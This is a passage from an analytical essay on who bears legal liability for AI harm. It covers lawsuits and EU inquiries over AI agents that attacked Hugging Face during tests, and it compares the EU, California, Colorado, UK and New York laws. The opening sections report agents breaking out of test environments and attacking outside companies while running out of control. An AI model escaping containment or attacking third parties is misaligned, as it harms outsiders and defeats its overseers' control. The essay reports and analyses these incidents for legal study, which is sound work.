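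On 29 September, LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to prevent further attacks of this kind, and OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If the group can prove this, the case will concern what people at OpenAI did after they learned of the problem, and the court may not need to decide who is responsible when an agent does something nobody expected.

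California filed its own suit against OpenAI in November. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, addressed the companies' duties rather than the character of their models. She said that AI "must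 remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would ensure that companies followed the rules.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

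Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents attacked outsiders during tests. On their reading, a company has to manage the risks of a model it sells, but the Act does not cover an attack by a model that is not yet on the market.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The developers' best answer is that the duty applies to models they go on to release, so it may not cover an experimental model that never reaches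 the market. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model.

The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Act describes such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not fit an accident well, even one that involved an outside company like Hugging Face. AISI's test would fit slightly better, because AISI opened the connection on purpose, but it wanted the agents to attack only a practice network. AISI is also a British public body, and the Commission's questions did not concern its test.

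The dispute mainly affects which public authority can act. The exemption removes duties under the AI Act, but ordinary laws on computer intrusion and compensation still apply, and the Californian suits do not depend on the exemption.

### Did naming the model weaken demands on the labs?

Pressure on the companies grew in this case, whereas critics of phrases such as "the AI decided" would expect talk of rogue agents to reduce it. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. Lawsuits and the Commission's questions followed in the autumn. LASST used the idea of agency against OpenAI, arguing that if the software acts on the company's behalf, the company should answer for it, much as an employer answers for an employee. This is consistent with how people judged the developer in the bank story.

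This doesn't show that the wording increased the pressure. A breach of a well-known company would probably have brought lawsuits whatever OpenAI said about it. Comparing the two labs doesn't help much either, because the incidents were different. Anthropic described its model's conduct harshly and California sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, while Anthropic's had used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. The people making demands were also mostly executives, lawyers and officials, who know that there is a company behind the model. Members of the public who saw only a headline about a rogue AI may have drawn a different conclusion.

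Naming the model as the cause may have changed which remedies people asked for. If the cause is an open internet connection, the remedy is to close it, and AISI has stopped giving agents open internet access by default in such tests. Closing the connection is not enough if the cause is biased reasoning, because companies also sell agents that need the internet for their work. Anthropic has added pre-release tests for such behaviour. But attention to the model's character could distract people from simpler precautions. AISI (2026) guarded against this in publishing its findings on Mythos 5 by insisting that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

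By early December, less than five months after OpenAI's disclosure, no court had ruled on who was legally responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. By comparison, the verdict in the Key Largo case came more than six years after the crash.

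## How laws decide who answers for AI harm

A law on AI harm has to specify who must prevent the harm or pay for it, such as a manufacturer, an employer or a driver. Its wording is therefore evidence of whom lawmakers regard as the decision maker. The main laws that Europe and the United States passed between 2024 and 2026 mostly name companies, but they differ on which company is responsible and what it must do.

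### The EU AI Act and its paradoxes

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on the organisations that supply or deploy "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Suppliers must test these systems, document them and make sure people can oversee them.

A sociologist working in Luhmann's tradition studied how the Act defines the harms it is meant to prevent. She compared the European Commission's 2021 draft, the versions the Council and the Parliament proposed in 2022 and 2023, a leaked table that set the drafts side by side, and the agreed text. She also read the earlier ethics guidelines of 2019 and policy paper of 2020. In each document, she looked at how the text connects the present with the future, what it counts as harm, and how it relates decision-makers to the people affected.

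She found that the Act describes nearly every harm from AI as a harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Earlier rules on nuclear power and genetic engineering dealt mainly with health and the environment. In her view, the wider approach produces three paradoxes.

The first is that the Act treats fundamental rights as a fixed standard for AI systems, although it exists because AI may undermine those rights. A defender of the Act can reply that a law against burglary also protects property because property is not safe. She partly concedes this, since the Act's duties are more concrete than the rights behind them. But courts weigh rights against other interests case by case, so in practice engineers cannot test for a violation the way they would test a brake. For example, hiring software that prefers applicants who live near the office may reduce the number of employees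 who quit, but it may also exclude most members of a minority. Someone has to judge whether that is acceptable, and testing the software cannot settle the question.

The second paradox is that deciding whether a system endangers society's values is itself a value judgment. Experts on nuclear safety could first estimate the chance of an accident and leave politicians to decide whether it was acceptable. The AI Act instead lists high-risk uses, which negotiators argued over, and she could find no rule for deriving the list. Defenders of the Act would seem right to reply that somebody always has to choose which harms count, and that elected politicians should do so openly. She also acknowledges that experts and politicians never fully separated their tasks in the past. Her worry about the next step is harder to answer, because private standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights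 will write much of the technical detail and may rank one value above another without anyone noticing.

She also objects that the Act lets the Commission add a use to the list if it is at least as risky as the existing entries, but provides no method for comparing them. This is slightly overstated, because Article 7 lists criteria for the comparison, including whether people can opt out of the outcome and whether they are in a weaker position than the deployer. These criteria come close to Luhmann's distinction, because someone who cannot opt out faces a danger rather than a risk. However, the Act does not specify how much weight each criterion should have.

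The third paradox is that the Act is supposed to make people trust AI because it respects their rights, but people need to trust AI only because it might not respect them. This is less strange than it sounds, since passengers trust a lift with a valid inspection certificate although they know that lifts can fall. Her better point is that trust makes little difference to people who have no choice, such as employees whose manager uses software to rate their work. Paaßen and colleagues made a similar point about the pedestrian and the taxi. A defender of the Act could answer that this is a good reason to put duties on the supplier and the employer, and that the rule is sensible but poorly described in terms of trust.

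She wrote before the Act took effect, so her prediction that it will fail to create trustworthy AI is still largely untested. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act works mainly through fines, and people who want compensation have to rely on other laws.

### Whom each law names

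| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to answer | What the law does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Suppliers and deployers | Sets safety duties, with fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software developers | Makes them pay without proof of carelessness |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Removes one defence |
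| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Divides fault in discrimination cases |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not yet fully in force | A company that the government has authorised | Moves responsibility for driving away from the person in the car |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Requires safety plans and incident reports |
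| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Requires safety plans and incident reports |

#### Liability without fault for software

The EU's new rules on defective products replace a 1985 directive. The preamble to *liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) calls liability without fault the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly.

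The directive treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it online, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. OpenAI therefore could not avoid these rules by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, as it can try to do in California. But under the directive, "information" is not a product. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the family will argue that the software was defective, and the company may argue that the harm came from information. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in the Character.AI case, between the app's design and the ideas in its conversations, and European courts will have to decide how to separate the two.

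The preamble also covers machines that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The EU has therefore rejected Matthias's conclusion about such machines, at least for compensation. However, the manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably use this defence often, and it is somewhat at odds with the rule on unexpected behaviour.

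Injured people must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the technology makes this excessively difficult, they need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it. They do not have to explain how the AI works. Beck's theory implies that this kind of reform is needed.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped in such cases. Claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, said the withdrawal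 would benefit only large technology companies.

#### Removing a defence

California's AB 316 consists mainly of one rule. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule stops companies and users from naming the AI as the decision maker, but it doesn't specify who the decision maker is.

AB 316 also leaves room for a similar argument, because defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A company may not argue that its software decided by itself to delete a customer's records, but it may argue that no careful engineer could have foreseen the deletion. That argument could succeed in a negligence case, so AB 316 does not close the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The argument is less of a threat to someone suing over a defective product, because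 strict liability depends less on what the company could foresee.

#### Dividing fault between companies

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers when software has contributed to illegal discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Suppose an employer's screening software illegally rejects an applicant because of her age and she loses $50,000. If the court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the employer, the developer owes her $30,000 and the employer owes her $20,000. The law does not itself let her collect the full $50,000 from either one, so she could lose the developer's share if it goes bankrupt. The developer owes nothing if the employer used the software in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to.

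*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* treats the division of liability between developer and deployer as largely a matter for the companies' contracts. But Colorado law usually voids a contract term that makes the employer cover any damages for the developer's own part in the discrimination. Without this limit, a powerful developer could make every small customer take on its liability.

The rule covers only discrimination, so it would not help the woman from the earlier example, whose bank refused her a mortgage because a data broker had confused her with a debtor. Other parts of the law would help her. The bank would have to tell her that software had influenced the decision, let her correct the record and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who "does not default to the system output". A clerk's ten-second look would not be enough. If the bank failed to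 do this, she could not sue under the new law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half a full-time post.

#### Moving responsibility out of the car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who counts as the driver. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it is safe enough to travel without anyone watching the road, and a company must then take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for careless driving if the car was driving itself at the time. The user-in-charge must still insure the car, and must take over if it gives proper warning. The government planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

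This is the clearest attempt to prevent a moral crumple zone, but it would not have protected the drivers in Tempe or Key Largo, whose cars still needed their attention. Until the government authorises a car, the person behind the wheel remains responsible, even if the car does nearly all the driving.

#### Disclosure before any harm

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law compensates victims, but both make developers write down which risks they considered and what they decided to do about them. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could use the plan to show that the company knew about the danger, which would make it harder for the company to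 claim that the harm didn't result from anyone's decision.

### One accident under three laws

Suppose a self-driving car is taking its owner home in heavy rain while he watches a film, as the manual permits. A software update from a small supplier has made the car worse at detecting cyclists in rain, and it hits one. Her injuries and lost earnings come to 95,000 in the local currency. The crash also destroys a laptop worth 5,000 that she used only for work. By the time she claims compensation, the supplier is bankrupt.

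| | EU, under the new directive | Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays her | The carmaker | The owner's insurer | Probably the carmaker, if she proves a defect |
| How much | 95,000 | 100,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| Does the supplier's bankruptcy reduce her compensation? | No | No | Probably not |
| What happens to the owner? | He owes nothing under the directive | He cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving | The carmaker may argue that he was careless |

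In the EU, the carmaker is liable for the software it built into the car, and for the update if it supplied or approved it. The supplier is liable too, and the cyclist can claim the full amount from either. The directive excludes property used only for work, so she would have to claim for the laptop under national law. Many European countries have strict rules for traffic accidents, so in practice the owner's insurer might pay first and then try to recover the money from the carmaker.

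In Britain, an earlier law from 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against the carmaker. This separates who pays from who decided more completely than the other two systems do, because the cyclist gets her money from an insurer that made no decision about the car's software, and she doesn't have to find out who did.

In California, AB 316 prevents the carmaker from arguing that the car acted by itself, but ordinary product liability law determines who must pay. If the cyclist proves that the update made the car defective, she would probably win even without AB 316. The statute changes the result only if the forbidden argument would have persuaded the jury.

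Colorado's rule on dividing fault does not apply to an accident like this, because it covers only discrimination.

If the cyclist had been riding without lights, each of the three systems could reduce her compensation.

### Did public blame produce these laws?

The surveys showed that most people want some regulation of AI, but not that anger at AI companies led to any particular law. California's and Colorado's records allow a closer look at whether it did.

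AB 316 seems the most likely candidate. Its author, Maggy Krell, linked it to public anger, saying that AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024, about three months before Krell introduced the bill. But the Raines did not sue OpenAI until August 2025, after the Assembly had passed the bill by 70 votes to 1 in May, so their case cannot explain that vote, though it may have made the final one easier.

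Lawmakers were also responding to a defence that defendants had hardly ever tried. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reported "no examples" of a defendant using it successfully and gave only one example of an attempt, Air Canada. The analysis reproduced a BBC article that attributed Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, so the story of a company blaming its chatbot reached the legislature in an exaggerated form. The story may have persuaded some members, but the committee's staff were explaining an existing bill, so their analysis is weak evidence of why anyone proposed it.

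Support from organised groups is another possible explanation. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored the bill. Many labour unions supported it, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who sue companies. These groups may have shared the public's anger, but some also had an interest in easier lawsuits. One supporter insisted that the bill would not make it easier for victims to prove their cases. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), however, the Senate's budget committee thought the bill might help plaintiffs succeed and encourage more people to sue.

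Industry pressure had a clearer effect on the bill's text. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that the bill might exclude evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other parties. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025, and the final law expressly protects all three kinds of evidence. A week later the Assembly approved the amended bill by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

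Existing law may also explain why the bill passed so easily. In another analysis, the California Legislature warned that defendants might try to use an old rule under which an independent cause can free them from liability. No court had accepted this defense for AI, so legislators could confirm what most lawyers already expected at little political risk. Public blame probably helped the bill, but the near-unanimous votes are easier to explain by how little it changed the law.

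Colorado's experience counts more strongly against the idea that blame drives legislation. In 2024 the state passed a broad law requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, but it never took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about costs, and a widespread fear in the technology industry that companies would avoid the state. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, the governor signed its replacement.

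Colorado's new law dropped the duties to assess a system's effects and run a risk management programme. If public blame had been the main force behind the change, we would expect stricter duties. But the change only partly favoured industry. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the liability rules may lead companies to keep the same precautions voluntarily, and points out that the new law applies more widely to banks and health care organisations.

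Lobbying has continued over the detailed rules. For a hearing on 26 October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another year before companies must comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules at the same hearing. Such disputes can decide how much a law achieves, but few members of the public follow them.

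California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very powerful AI models to take precautions against disasters, and it would have let the state sue them. Several polls found that most Californians supported the bill, but OpenAI opposed it and warned that it could drive engineers and companies out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set standards by a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using it in high-risk settings. In effect, he treated the decision to deploy a model as the important one, while the bill's supporters focused on the developer's decisions.

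A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the idea of safety plans but relied mainly on disclosure. In September 2026 he signed two laws on independent AI audits, this time with OpenAI's support. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Companies seem to accept rules about records and audits more readily than rules that could make them pay for a disaster. Blame may help put a subject before a legislature, but in these cases costs and competition between states better explain which rules survived.

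Other laws can be explained without a scandal. The British Act followed a long review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform. The EU's stated reasons for revising the product directive included outdated definitions and legal uncertainty, and it also wanted to encourage companies and consumers to adopt new technology. But official reasons can leave out political motives.

### Should developers pay?

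The main argument for making developers liable is that they make the decisions that are hardest for anyone else to check. A cyclist cannot test the software in a passing car, and the car's owner can do little more than install the updates. The developer can run more tests, delay a release or withdraw a faulty version, and having to pay for injuries gives it a financial reason to do so.

Strict liability also gives a company a reason to limit a dangerous activity, even one it carries out carefully. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence rules can encourage people to do too much of such an activity. Suppose a company's delivery robots are worth $3 million a year more to its customers than they cost to run, but cause $5 million a year in injuries to pedestrians that no reasonable precaution would reduce. Under negligence, the careful company pays nothing and keeps running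 the robots, although society loses $2 million a year overall. Under strict liability, it would have to raise its prices to cover the injuries, and its customers would no longer find the robots worth the price.

Critics reply that strict liability can also discourage products that make people safer. In the earlier hypothetical example, human drivers in a city injured 80 pedestrians a year and driverless taxis would injure 40. Suppose each injury costs $100,000. If human drivers pay only for the 30 injuries they caused through carelessness, they pay $3 million. A taxi firm under strict liability would pay $4 million, despite causing half as many injuries. This problem is real, but it is an argument against applying strict liability to the taxis alone. If human drivers and their insurers also had to pay for every injury, they would owe $8 million, twice as much as the taxi firm.

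A second objection is that developers of general-purpose AI cannot control what their customers do with it. If a clinic uses a chatbot to calculate drug doses against the developer's instructions, the clinic knows the patients and could have checked the doses. Colorado frees the developer from liability for uses it did not intend or advertise. The EU's directive is stricter. It requires courts to consider uses that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, including some kinds of misuse, and does not let a warning make up for an unsafe design. The European rule seems better where misuse is common, because a developer that knows thousands of clinics ignore its instructions has decided to keep selling to them. Where misuse is rare and hard to predict, the clinic should bear most of the cost.

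Making developers pay could also make users careless. The usual remedy is to let courts consider the user's fault, but this brings back the possibility that jurors will shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user. Lawmakers can limit the problem by treating bystanders differently from users. The cyclist took no part in the decision to use the car, so its owner's carelessness is little reason to reduce her compensation.

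Opponents also fear that liability will ruin small developers. The EU's directive offers a way to reduce this risk. A carmaker that builds a small company's software into its cars can make a binding agreement not to reclaim compensation from that company, while victims can still collect from the carmaker. The directive also exempts free software that people develop outside any business.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by the legal scholar Valerie Hans that found no support for some companies' worry that juries will make them pay simply because they are rich. The jurors she studied did expect companies to act more carefully than individuals, which could still lead to large awards. Many people would defend this higher standard, since a company usually has more knowledge and more staff to prevent harm.

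Liability is least effective against the largest disasters. A developer worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so liability gives its owners no financial reason to prevent the other $90 billion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted security researcher Paul Scharre's warning that regulating the most advanced AI only after "concrete harms materialize" would almost certainly be too late. This is a good argument for adding safety duties and disclosure rules to liability rather than replacing it, since liability can still compensate people for ordinary accidents. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the difference, but nobody has records for disasters AI might cause that compare with the millions of past crashes motor insurers use to set prices.
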